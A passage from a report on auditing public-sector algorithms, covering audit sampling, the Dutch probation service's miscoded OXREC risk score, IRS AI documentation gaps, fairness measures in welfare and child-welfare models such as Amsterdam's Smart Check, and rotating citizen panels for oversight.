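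A sample of this size also gives only a rough idea of how many people are affected. If 3 flags out of 299 show the fault, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or 4 to 58 of the agency's 2,000 flags. The sample is enough to prove that there is a problem, but the agency would have to search all its records to find the people to compensate.

If 15% of flags on one group and 25% of those on another are wrong, auditors need about 250 flags from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A group with 5% of all flags would contribute only about 15 to a random sample of 299, so auditors should sample it separately. They also need to check some unflagged claims, because checking only flagged ones would not reveal a fault that makes the model miss people.

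### Recalculating OXREC

The justice inspectorate worked on the probation service from January to October 2025. Its investigators read the source code, the design documents and the version history, and checked the weights and formulas against those that OXREC's developers at Oxford had published. They found three faults, all present since the service began using the score in 2018:

- The software used the formula for prisoners on people who were not in prison, and the other way round. This made the risk look too high for people outside prison and too low for prisoners.
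- It treated people who had been detained for less than six months as if they had not been in prison.
- It gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 in the general reoffending score instead of 0.571, so drug users' scores were too low.

For people with short detentions, two of these faults cancelled out. The software put them in the wrong group and then used the wrong formula for that group, so they ended up with the right formula. An auditor who tested only such cases would have found nothing wrong with the choice of formula. If a programmer had corrected the swap but not the six-month error, the software would have started using the wrong formula for these people.

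The service had also left out two of the original model's characteristics. To avoid discrimination, it replaced each person's migration background with a fixed value, giving everyone 30.75% of the weight for having one, the share of Swedish prisoners with a migration background. It had no data on severe mental illness, such as psychosis, so it scored everyone as if they had none.

To estimate the combined effect, the inspectorate generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, and calculated the risk for each one twice, once as the developers intended and once with the service's software. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* gives these results:

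| Prediction | Same risk category | Category too low | Category too high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any new offence | 78.8% | 14.4% | 6.7% |
| A new violent offence | 94.2% | 4.2% | 1.7% |

The inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), says that the service assessed the risk incorrectly in about a quarter of its recommendations. The report doesn't support that. Its figure of 21% is a share of simulated combinations, each counted once, however rare it is in real life. Men and women, for instance, have equal weight whatever their shares among the service's clients. The comparison also uses the original model, which includes migration background and so would have treated people differently because of their origin. Part of the 21% therefore reflects differences from a model that the service had good legal reasons not to use.

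A better estimate would come from real cases. The service used OXREC about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, and if it kept the answers, someone could recalculate the scores from them using the correct formulas and weights. That would show how many people the software errors had put in the wrong category. It wouldn't show the effect of ignoring severe mental illness, because officers had nowhere to enter it.

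Even without a reliable count, recalculation showed that the software had produced wrong scores for seven years, which no other method in these three audits could have shown. The missing paperwork would not have led anyone to the errors, because none of the service's four reoffending scores had the impact assessment that the GDPR requires, and the inspectorate found errors in the software for only one of them.

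### The US tax agency's missing records

In late September 2026, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) published an audit of five high-impact AI systems that help the IRS choose its cases. ExecutiveGov reports that two had no documented impact assessment. The other three had assessments, but the IRS had completed them under guidance older than M-25-21, the White House memo that now sets the rules.

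Four of the five also had no records of testing. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that IRS managers and data scientists told the auditors they had checked the data but had not prioritised documenting or standardising the checks. The data may well have been good enough, but without records nobody outside the teams can confirm it, and a new employee would struggle to repeat the work.

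Neither account mentions that TIGTA recalculated any scores, so the audit doesn't show whether the IRS selected the wrong taxpayers. But it does give a reason to check, because all five systems take data from a warehouse that, according to its internal web page, should not be relied on in place of the source systems for operational decisions. Auditors could test the warehouse data by comparing 299 randomly chosen records with the originals, and could check whether the cases that the models selected turned out to contain errors. In an earlier audit, described in Accounting Today's *IRS leveraging AI for audits amid layoffs*, TIGTA said that the IRS should use past examination results to monitor its models.

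Paperwork checks are still useful because they are quick and can cover many systems, and under M-25-21 a missing impact assessment is itself a breach. Unless a waiver or exemption applied, the IRS should have stopped using the two systems that lacked one in April 2026. Instead it agreed to finish the assessments by November. An agency that keeps no test records is also more likely to miss its own mistakes. A document review in 2019 could have found that the probation service had too few software tests to detect the swapped formulas, although it could not have found the swap itself.

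### Reporting and following up

Auditors who find a serious fault should report it without waiting for the final report. The justice inspectorate told the probation service's directors about its first findings in July 2025, three months before it finished its investigation, and the service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn. The public and the courts did not learn of the findings until February 2026.

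The audit report should state the software version, the period examined, how the auditors drew the sample, and what they didn't examine, so that someone else can repeat the test. It should also estimate how many people any fault affected and set a deadline for each correction. If auditors recommend pausing the model, they should consider what staff would do in the meantime. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that when the Dutch Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

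Some effects may be impossible to reconstruct by the time of an audit. The Dutch justice ministry says in its response to Parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), that nobody can establish afterwards whether probation officers would have given different advice with correct scores, because the advice always rested on human judgement. If officers had recorded their own assessment before seeing the score, auditors could at least have counted how often they changed it.

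For the follow-up, auditors should rerun the failed cases and test a new random sample in case the repair caused other errors. A letter from the agency saying the problem is fixed is not enough. The inspectorate asked the probation service to report its progress every six months and to verify the software after every change. The service paused OXREC on 12 February 2026 and promised a full check before using it again. Until then, officers assess risk without the score, for example with a colleague checking their work. The ministry expected to update Parliament in the autumn.

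### When to audit again

An agency can plan for audits at fixed intervals, and they do not depend on anyone noticing a problem first. They are also the best way to catch slow changes. OXREC's Swedish data became too old gradually, so no single event would have prompted an audit. The drawback is delay, because if faults begin at random times, an annual audit starts on average six months after a fault does, and an audit every three years starts 18 months after.

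An audit after each model update can catch new errors much sooner if the agency counts more than new code as an update. A lower threshold, a new data source or a different group of claimants can change the results just as much. The launch should also count as an update, since OXREC had its faults from the start. A change in the law calls for an audit because a model may have learned from decisions made under the old rules, and because an impact assessment can immediately become outdated, as those at the IRS did.

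A rise in complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but the agency has to distinguish it from ordinary variation. If 20 claimants a month win their appeals on average, and the appeals are independent, the number will reach 30 by chance about once in four years. If a fault doubled the average to 40, the number would almost certainly reach 30 within a month or two. An agency that investigated whenever the number reached 30 would have few false alarms and still detect a large fault quickly.

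Complaints don't reveal faults that people can't see. A suspect who reads "high risk" in a probation report can't tell that the software used the formula for a different group. Warnings from outside experts can help if the agency acts on them. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that OXREC's use of a neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* records that the probation service decided there was no discrimination and took no steps to measure it. Van Dijck's warning was about a different problem, but an audit of the code at that point could have uncovered the swapped formulas five years and, at the recent rate of use, more than 200,000 assessments earlier.

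The benefits agency could combine these approaches. Outside auditors would recalculate all its scores every year, which takes little work once they have access, and carry out a full audit with reopened files every three years. An update to the model, a relevant change in the law or 30 successful appeals in a month would bring the next full audit forward. The auditors should be able to decide to bring it forward themselves, because managers who have just approved an update have little reason to ask for an audit.

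## Auditing against public values rather than efficiency

Auditors can recalculate a score to tell whether the software does what its designers intended. Whether the results are acceptable is a separate question, and the answer depends on what the auditors measure.

If all the reviewers at the invented benefits agency perform like reviewer A, the agency makes 1,520 correct suspensions, which recover 1,500 euros each, or 2.28 million euros in total. An auditor who looked only at savings would pass the system. But the agency also wrongly suspends 280 people, including 126 single parents. Single parents make up a fifth of its 50,000 claimants, so it wrongly suspends 1.26% of them and 0.39% of everyone else.

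To catch this, auditors need values criteria, which test a system for fairness, dignity, lawfulness or public acceptability instead of speed, savings or accuracy.

### Turning a value into a test

No auditor can check a rule that says only "the system must be fair". The agency can turn it into a test in five steps, shown here for equal treatment:

- Name the value precisely enough that someone could disagree with it. Here, an entitled claimant's risk of losing money by mistake should not depend much on their family situation.
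- Say who bears the harm. It falls on the wrongly suspended claimants, and single parents have no partner's income to fall back on.
- Choose a measure. The agency counts wrong suspensions as a share of all claimants in each group.
- Set a limit before anyone sees the results. Suppose the agency may wrongly suspend at most 0.6% of any group, and no group's rate may be more than 1.5 times the rate for everyone else.
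- State what happens if the system breaks the limit. The agency must keep paying flagged claimants until it has finished investigating them, and stop using the model if it fails again after three months.

The system fails on both counts, since 1.26% is more than twice the limit and 3.3 times the rate for other claimants.

The limit needs both the ratio and the 0.6% ceiling. With only the ratio, the agency could pass by wrongly suspending 336 of the other claimants instead of 154, which would help nobody. With only the ceiling, it could concentrate almost all its mistakes on one small group. Moon and Guha find a similar problem in systems that ration services by rank. As places run short, the ratio between two groups' chances of getting one can grow without bound, even though the absolute gap shrinks.

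In practice nobody knows that the number is exactly 126, so auditors have to estimate it. If 810 of the 1,800 suspensions fall on single parents, auditors could reopen 200 of those at random. Finding 31 wrong ones would mean that the agency wrongly suspends between about 0.9% and 1.7% of single parents, and even the low end is over the limit. A smaller sample might not settle whether the limit was breached, and the agency should decide beforehand whether the system passes in that case. If the system passes unless auditors can prove a breach, the agency gains by keeping samples small. Requiring auditors to rule out a breach before the system passes gives the agency a reason to pay for more data.

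An agency that has not agreed in advance to the consequences of an audit can dispute its findings. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) reports that Chile's social development ministry rejected an external audit of its childhood alert system. The audit had found that the system relied on variables that measured poverty more than children's safety, and so directed too many interventions at poor neighbourhoods.

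### Dignity, explanation and the right to contest

The same steps work for values that seem harder to measure. The limits below are only examples, and elected politicians or a panel chosen by lottery could set the real ones.

| Value | Who bears the harm | Measure | Limit | If the system breaks the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dignity | Everyone the agency investigates, including people who broke the rules | Share who say the agency treated them as a person and let them give their side | At least 80% | No unannounced home visits until a repeat survey passes |
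| Explanation | Everyone whose payment stops | Share who can name the fact the agency relied on and what would disprove it | At least 80% | No suspensions until a new letter passes |
| Right to contest | People the agency wrongly suspends | Share who have their money back within 30 days | At least 90% | Payments resume for everyone with an open appeal |

Researchers have already tried survey questions about dignity. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note taking*, a peer-reviewed article, describes an experiment that randomly assigned 1,127 carers in England to one of three accounts of how a social worker took notes about someone called Alex: by hand, with an AI tool whose summary the social worker checked, or with the same tool and no check. The carers then judged whether the process treated Alex as a person, let Alex speak freely and gave Alex enough control. According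 to a presentation published by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, people were fairly happy with the tool if a human checked its output, but strongly disliked it without a check.

Those carers were judging a story about somebody else. Auditors would have to ask the questions of people the agency has investigated, and some of them will be afraid to answer. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), one person told Amnesty International that a benefit fraud investigation in Denmark was like "sitting at the end of the gun". The auditors should therefore run the survey themselves and phone a sample of those who don't reply.

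An agency can meet a duty to explain by sending a letter that nobody understands. The measure in the table tests whether the reader understands the letter, so a long and legally perfect letter can fail. Auditors should also check that the letters are true. Where letters give an undeclared address as the reason for suspicion, auditors can correct the address in a copy of each file and run the model again. If the model still flags most of these claimants, the letters are not giving the real reason.

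Auditors assessing the right to contest shouldn't rely on the share of appeals that succeed. That share was 65% after reviewer A's decisions, but only half of the 280 wrongly suspended people had appealed, so the agency would fail the 90% limit by a wide margin.

### Why fairness measures conflict

There are several reasonable tests of equal treatment, and the agency's system passes some of them. Suppose that 900 of the 10,000 single parents and 1,100 of the 40,000 other claimants are not entitled to their payments.

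| | Single parents | Other claimants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct suspensions | 684 | 836 |
| Wrong suspensions | 126 | 154 |
| Share of claimants without entitlement whom the agency suspends | 76% | 76% |
| Share of suspensions that are wrong | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| Share of entitled claimants whom the agency suspends | 1.4% | 0.4% |

A manager could truthfully say that the system catches invalid claims equally well in both groups and that suspensions are equally likely to be correct in each, even though a single parent with a valid claim is three and a half times as likely as her neighbours to have it suspended.

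The cause is the difference in underlying rates, which are 9% for single parents and 2.75% for the others. For any group, let *p* be the share of claimants without entitlement, *r* the share of those whom the agency suspends, and *v* the share of suspensions that are wrong. Correct suspensions then equal *r* × *p* times the size of the group. Wrong suspensions equal the correct ones times *v* / (1 − *v*). Dividing by the number of entitled claimants gives the risk to an entitled person:

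risk = *r* × *p* / (1 − *p*) × *v* / (1 − *v*)

If *r* and *v* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the risks must also differ, unless the agency suspends nobody or makes no wrong suspensions.

The agency could lower single parents' risk of wrong suspension by requiring a higher score before it suspends them. Suppose this left 39 wrong suspensions and 400 correct ones. The agency would then wrongly suspend 0.39% of each group, but it would catch only 44% of invalid claims from single parents, compared with 76% from others. Of the suspensions it made, 9% would be wrong among single parents and 16% among others. Single parents would also face a different threshold because of their family situation, which some people would call unequal treatment in itself.

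A more accurate model could reduce bias on several measures at once, even though the measures cannot all be equal across groups. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, therefore overstates the tradeoff when it claims, in its analysis of a welfare model in Amsterdam, that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

Statistics can't settle which measure matters most. Someone who cares mainly about innocent people will look at the risk to entitled claimants, while someone who wants a flag to mean the same thing for everybody will look at the share of suspensions that are wrong. The underlying rates may also be wrong, because agencies usually estimate them from past investigations, and a group that investigators distrusted may seem to break the rules more often than it does.

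### Value judgements inside the Allegheny tool

Designers make some value judgements long before an audit begins. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* (Gerchick et al., 2023) examines the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the score that child-welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County see. The tool's developers had described their threshold for selecting variables as "rather arbitrary" in a footnote. The paper treats such choices as policy decisions that nobody debated, and looks closely at three of them.

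The developers reported the tool's accuracy for individual children, but staff see one result for the whole household, based largely on the highest score among the children. If a five-year-old alleged victim scores 5 out of 20 and a 15-year-old sibling scores 18, the household counts as high risk, and staff must open an investigation unless a supervisor overrides the rule. When scores were combined this way in the county's data, 33% of Black households and 20% of other households counted as high risk, a difference that household size did not explain.

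The model also used juvenile probation records, which 27% of Black households and 9% of other households had. When the researchers retrained it without those records, it became only slightly less accurate. The chance that it would rank a child whom the authorities later removed from home above one they did not remove fell from 73.9% to 73.7%. Among families with a probation record, the share labelled high risk fell by more than 10%.

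Other variables record whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail or eligible for certain public benefits. A parent who was jailed once is flagged permanently, even without a conviction. These variables affect the right to contest a score, because a parent could find every record accurate and still have no way to lower the score. An auditor could count how many of a model's variables a person can correct or change.

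The study used referrals from 2010 to 2014 and a version of the model that the county has since replaced. The county had not commented on the findings when the researchers published them. The 33% and 20% do not by themselves show that the labels are wrong, because the true risk could differ between the groups. This is hard to check because the model predicts removals, which the county itself decides on, partly using the score.

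The county argues in its defence that accuracy is an ethical duty. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services agreed with two ethicists it had consulted, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, that choosing a less accurate way to predict risk would itself be ethically questionable. The county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page still cites their review. This is a strong argument for using the tool if the alternative is less accurate decisions, because a child the hotline misses may be hurt. It is a much weaker argument for keeping the probation records, which would improve one measure of accuracy by two-tenths of a percentage point but place extra suspicion on families with a record.

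### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam made such choices deliberately. In 2019 it began developing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation, which caseworkers were then doing themselves. Investigators can demand bank statements or visit applicants' homes, and more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint report by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse and the newspaper Trouw. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors, save 2.4 million euros a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

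It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, and the city left out gender, nationality and age. It also chose a type of model whose reasoning people can follow. The first version was still biased by most measures, as the figures from Lighthouse show:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
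| Wrong flags, as a share of people who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the last measure, Dutch applicants fared worse under the model. The city chose to measure wrong flags as a share of the whole group, as the invented agency does, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It argued that the share of flags that are wrong reflects a model's efficiency more than harm to vulnerable groups.

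The city then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, so that the model would stop associating a non-Western nationality with errors. The gap almost disappeared in tests. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch nationals.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. Lighthouse found that the bias had returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

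The city's own evaluation was more favorable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, a knowledge platform for the city, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer wrong flags, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts disagree even on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, so it is hard to say which is right about performance. The two findings on bias may be compatible, because if the model wrongly flagged 10% of applicants and half of them were women, a gap of 22% or more would arise by chance nearly one time in five.

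Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty, although the project manager wanted another 12 months of testing. The city council agreed with his decision the following April. No test could have ruled out discrimination with certainty. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible, and that it can only really be established afterwards. If the city had set a numerical limit and planned a sample size, it could have learned whether the model was acceptable.

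The choice of groups also limited what the city could find. Lighthouse found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and that the correction for nationality had widened this gap. The city told the journalists that it had not checked whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because five yes-or-no characteristics give 32 combinations, which would leave an average of about 50 of the pilot's applications in each.

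After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found their decisions biased. It promised a report on their biases but has postponed it several times. If an agency plans to replace a model that breaks a limit, it should apply the same limit to the replacement.

The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. The entry still contains the claim, based on the tests before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics.

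### Nesta's label

Smart Check's strongest critics were the Participation Council, an advisory group of benefit recipients and advocates. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop, partly because it thought it disproportionate to process everyone's data to find the roughly 3% of applications that were fraudulent. This objection didn't concern the choice of measure, and equal error rates can't resolve it, so an audit also needs a way to test whether the public accepts the system.

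*Successfully embedding AI in public services will require public oversight*, from the British innovation foundation Nesta, argues that most checks on public-sector AI cover technical performance and legal compliance but leave out citizens. Nesta has tried to include them through a "social acceptability" label, now called the AI Social Readiness Advisory Label. Members of the public learn about a specific tool, discuss its risks and say which safeguards they want, and Nesta summarises their views for officials.

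Two trials in 2025 involved 281 people in 36 workshops, according to Nesta's *Public AI assurance*. The first covered Consult, a government tool that analyses responses to public consultations. The second covered Magic Notes, which transcribes and summarises social workers' meetings. Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025) reports that 13% of participants in the Magic Notes trial were satisfied with how social care worked, and that after discussion 74% thought the tool's benefits outweighed its risks. Because the two figures measure different things, they do not show that discussion changed anyone's mind about the tool.

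About 89% of participants agreed that human oversight was a necessary safeguard, and Nesta reports that people worried about social workers failing to check the summaries. Participants wanted spot checks and quality reviews by managers. An agency could give auditors a standard to test by planting errors in summaries and requiring social workers to catch, say, 80% of them.

Each trial produced a label with recommendations, but the label is only advisory, so a poor result does not oblige anyone to stop. The label can also arrive late. Magic Notes launched in 2023, and Social Enterprise UK's *Public backs use of Beam's AI tool in social care* says that 65,000 practitioners now use it. Neither tool scores people, so the trials don't show how the public would judge a fraud model. De Koning, Smart Check's project manager, doubted that the whole Participation Council would ever have supported it.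 But asking the public does not always lead to a refusal. Nesta's participants were mostly positive, and so were residents of Antakya, in Turkey, who in 2024 reviewed a tool for assessing earthquake damage.

### Who sets the limits, and what savings are worth

People disagree about these values. In a British survey reported by Think Digital Partners, 56% of Labour voters put public support for AI in public services first, while 28% of Conservative voters preferred cost savings. An audit that leaves values out is still not neutral, because the developers choose a measure and may choose it for convenience. Asking people what they value at least makes the disagreement visible. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) proposes a way to find out which ideas of fairness people hold.

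Auditors have no mandate to rank values, but they can measure results against limits that others have set. Where there are no limits, they can report several measures side by side and say which groups do worse on each. Gerchick and colleagues did this and declined to say what result would be acceptable. Elected politicians have the mandate to rank values, but they need to be asked in time. Amsterdam's councillors heard about Smart Check only in the month its pilot was due to begin, after years of work on the system.

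Most values criteria in use are easy to pass, as critics complain. Yorke analysed 37 UK and EU documents on checking AI in public services and found that they leave important choices about measures and acceptable results to the organisations being checked. An agency can pick a measure on which its model does well, test only a few groups, or set a limit that no system would break. Publishing the measure, groups and limit before the test prevents the first two problems only if outsiders can object to the choices. Auditors can expose a lax limit by showing that a system almost everyone agrees was unfair would pass it.

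The most serious objection is that efficiency is itself a value. Taxpayers are entitled to have their money spent properly, and money lost to invalid claims can't help anyone in need. Claimants benefit too, since an overpayment caught early does not grow into a debt. An audit should therefore measure efficiency and set a limit for it, as with the other criteria. On Lighthouse's account, Smart Check would have failed that test as well, because it cost about half a million euros to develop and led to more investigations with little improvement in what they found.

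Savings also have to be net of costs. The 2.28 million euros excludes the reviewers' wages, the work of restoring payments, and the rent arrears of 280 people who did nothing wrong. Some duties apply regardless of cost. If the law gives people the right to challenge an automated decision, an agency can't withhold that right because appeals are expensive.

Where a trade-off is legitimate, the agency can state its price. Raising the threshold for single parents would prevent 87 wrong suspensions but also lose 284 correct ones, at a cost of 426,000 euros, or about 4,900 euros for each wrong suspension avoided. People will disagree about whether that is too much, but they will be debating the actual choice. The agency should also look for a cheaper way to avoid the same mistakes, such as checking payroll records before it stops a payment.

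## Rotating citizen panels

If the benefits agency raised its threshold for single parents, it would lose about 4,900 euros in recoveries for each wrong suspension avoided. A panel of residents chosen by lottery could reasonably decide whether that is worth it, since residents pay for the benefits and some of them claim. The agency could disband the panel after one decision, but a rotating panel can return to the same model a year later and see what the agency did with its advice.

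The best-documented rotating panel is the permanent Citizens' Council in East Belgium, the German-speaking part of Belgium, which has about 77,000 residents and its own parliament. The parliament voted unanimously in February 2019 to set up the council, which was not designed to oversee algorithms. Niessen and Reuchamps (2022), who helped design the council as members of an expert group, describe it in *Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament*. The council picks topics and follows up results. For each topic, it convenes a separate, temporary assembly, which writes the recommendations.

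The fullest description of a panel on AI comes from Australia, where Carter, Aquino and colleagues ran a national citizens' jury in March and April 2023. They report on it in *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (2024).

| | East Belgium's council (2019 rules) | East Belgium's assemblies (2019 rules) | Australian jury on health AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 24 | 25 to 50 | 30 |
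| Drawn from | Former assembly members | Residents aged 16 or over | Adults in 6,000 randomly chosen households |
| Time served | 18 months | Set by the council for each topic | 18 days |
| Pay | €64 per meeting, doubled if it lasts more than four hours | Same as the council | A$1,015 in total |
| Votes needed | Two-thirds of those present, if there is no consensus | Four-fifths, if there is no consensus | 24 jurors |

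### The question

An agency can protect a system from criticism by narrowing the question it puts to a panel. A panel that may only discuss how to word suspension letters can't say that the suspensions should stop. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council objected to searching every applicant's data. That objection would have been left out if the council had been asked only which fairness measure was best.

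The Australian researchers asked under which circumstances, "if any", health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. The RSA, a British charity that works on social policy, asked its own jury a similar question: "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use an automated decision system?" Because both questions include "if any", a panel can answer "none".

Panels sometimes go beyond the question they are given. The Australian jurors received evidence about diagnosis and screening, but many of their recommendations were about health AI in general. In East Belgium, the public proposed care workers as a topic, and the council widened it to include people who receive care, according to Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps (2024), in *Le Parlement de la Communauté germanophone comme laboratoire de participation citoyenne*.

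Panels asked a very broad question tend to give advice that is hard to apply. The Australian jury's first recommendation, for example, was an overarching charter for health AI under independent governance, which a hospital could welcome without changing any of its software. The benefits agency would get more useful answers by asking whether it should keep using the fraud score next year and, if so, how many wrong suspensions are tolerable. Auditors can turn that number into a limit.

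Who chooses the topic also matters. East Belgium at first required public proposals to collect 100 signatures, and in the first round only two did. Five years later, parliament revised the law. Pesch, a journalist at the Belgian broadcaster BRF, reported that parliament's presiding board could now propose topics and that the council would choose from three proposals. Velghe, Bottin and colleagues write that at least one topic must now come from the board (*The Ostbelgien Model*, 2025). They see some benefit in this, since parliament can ask for advice before it legislates, but think that parliament's growing control over the agenda needs watching. The benefits panel should be able to choose any of the agency's models for review, because otherwise the agency could keep its worst model off the agenda.

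### Selecting the members

Most people invited to join a panel turn it down. The Australian organisers wrote to 6,000 households and got 109 eligible replies, or 1.8%. East Belgium got 115 acceptances from 1,000 letters, or 11.5%, when it formed its first council. People who say yes probably have more free time and more confidence in meetings than those who don't.

Organisers usually hold two lotteries. The first decides who gets an invitation. For the second, they sort the volunteers by characteristics such as age, gender, education and place of residence, then draw members so that the panel resembles the population. This is called stratified selection.

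A single lottery often misses small groups, even if everyone invited accepts. If a group makes up 5% of residents, each seat has a 95% chance of going to someone outside it, so a panel of 24 has a 29% chance (0.95 to the power 24) of including nobody from the group. The panel would need 59 members to have a 95% chance of including at least one. With a stratified draw, the organisers can reserve a seat for the group.

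Stratification corrects only for traits the organisers record, and not always fully. In the Australian jury, 11 of the 30 members had a university degree, about three more than would match the population. Enthusiasm for the subject is harder to balance, but the RSA tried by recruiting people with positive, neutral and negative attitudes to AI. It also set minimums of 20% for disabled people and 20% for people from ethnic minorities.

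These methods still leave out most of the people whom a model has harmed. Suppose the benefits agency serves a city of 500,000 adults and wrongly suspends payments to 280 of them a year. A random panel of 24 would have about a 1.3% chance of including any of them. The agency could reserve six seats for people whose payments it has suspended, rightly or wrongly, and fill them by lottery. An outside organisation should run the draw, because the agency holds the list of names and could be tempted to leave off its fiercest critics.

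These members could be seen as judging their own case, but six members out of 24 can't pass a recommendation alone, or block one under a two-thirds rule. East Belgium's council may exclude anyone with "a very high personal interest" in a topic, though it must give reasons and the person can appeal. At a benefits agency, such a rule could remove everyone who knows what a suspension is like. It makes more sense to bar the agency's staff and suppliers, much as the Australian organisers barred clinicians and people who develop or introduce AI.

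The Australian organisers also excluded people who couldn't speak English in a group. That simplifies discussion, but a benefits panel should pay for interpreters, since claimants who struggle with the official language may be among those the model wrongly flags.

Larger panels make it easier to include small groups, but their members get less time to speak. If a six-hour meeting is split equally, each member of a panel of 24 has 15 minutes, while each member of a panel of 50 has about seven.

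### Paying people enough to come

The Australian jurors spent at least six hours online and about 18 hours in person, so their A$1,015 payment was at most about A$42 an hour. Most spent much longer than the minimum. The organisers also paid for travel, hotels and meals, and lent computers to people who needed them.

At East Belgium's 2019 rates, a full-day meeting of 24 people costs 3,072 euros in fees. If a benefits agency runs the panel, the fee might count as income and reduce a claimant's payment, or cause a mismatch that gets the claimant flagged. The agency should exempt the fee from its calculations before it sends invitations.

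### How fast to rotate

Under the 2019 rules, a third of East Belgium's 24-member council leaves every six months. Just after a change, eight members are new, eight have served for six months and eight for a year. If all the members were replaced at once, nobody at the next meeting would have attended one before.

Rotation makes it harder for an agency to win over the panel. Managers who have spent a year getting members used to their explanations must start again with eight new members, who may ask why the agency suspends payments before checking payroll records. How well this works is uncertain. The studies of East Belgium follow what happened to recommendations and don't measure whether members came to side with officials. Velghe and colleagues report that council members regularly meet ministers informally and sit in on committee meetings, which lets them follow up recommendations more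 closely than the original law required. Such contact may also lead members to share officials' views, which is a reason to limit how long each member serves.

The disadvantage of rotation is that some members leave before they see results. With 18-month terms, about half of the members would never see one of the benefits agency's full audits, which take place every three years. Some would hear managers promise a correction but leave before the deadline.

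East Belgium appears to have slowed its rotation. Pesch reports that the revised law aligned council terms with the assemblies, and Velghe and colleagues describe a third of the members leaving after each assembly. Assemblies now take place about once a year, so if members still serve for three rounds, a term lasts about three years. The benefits agency could do the same by replacing eight panel members each year, shortly after the auditors' annual recalculation of its scores. Everyone who served a full term would then see three annual results and one full audit. Three years is a long commitment, so the organisers would need reserve members to replace people who drop out.

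Each intake also has to keep the whole panel balanced. A random draw of eight people has a 66% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of residents. If the panel's only member from that group leaves, the organisers should fill that seat from the same group.

East Belgium reduces the loss of knowledge by drawing council members only from people who have already served in an assembly. This makes fewer people eligible, but it helps those who are not used to politics or public speaking. Velghe and colleagues found that, for most of these people, a first experience isn't always enough to make them want to take more charge of the process. The benefits agency could start with a one-off panel on whether to use the fraud score, then draw the first standing panel from its members.

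As members come and go, the staff gain influence. In East Belgium a permanent secretary, who works for the parliament, organises the meetings and manages the budget. Under the 2019 law the council supervises the secretary, appoints the moderators and sets up a committee to prepare the briefing documents. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026), however, describes the secretary supplying the information, inviting experts and choosing the moderator. If that happens in practice, the secretary has more say over what members hear than the law suggests.

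Staff capacity also limits what a panel can do. East Belgium planned one to three assemblies a year, but following up several sets of recommendations at once was too much work for the staff and the council. Parliament cut the number to five per legislative term. A benefits panel with one part-time secretary could probably review one model properly each year, but not ten. The panel should keep a public log of every recommendation, the agency's reply and any date the agency promised, so that new members don't have to rely on the secretary's memory.

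### What members hear before they decide

Panel members usually know little about the system at first, so the briefing can determine what they conclude. In 2019, the ICO worked with researchers on juries about explaining AI decisions. According to HERC, a health-data research centre in Manchester, jurors considered several scenarios and voted after each one on how important it was to receive an explanation. The ICO later acknowledged that the briefing had stressed how accurate AI systems were without covering their limitations, which may have led jurors to trust the decisions and undervalue explanations.

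In Australia, four experts recorded talks of 10 to 15 minutes each. One explained how AI works in health care, another how doctors currently screen and diagnose, and the other two covered AI's benefits and risks. Each expert checked the other three drafts. After ten days the jurors said what they still didn't know, and the researchers looked for more material. The weakness is that all four experts co-wrote the study, and its lead author ran the discussions. Nothing suggests they misled anyone, but a critic from outside the team might have noticed something they had all overlooked.

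The RSA ran its project in partnership with DeepMind, an AI developer with an interest in how the public sees automated decisions. This alone doesn't show that the briefing was biased. According to RSA's *Talk about artificial intelligence* (2019), the jurors were still very worried about bias in recruitment software, and some wanted an external body to set and enforce rules for employers.

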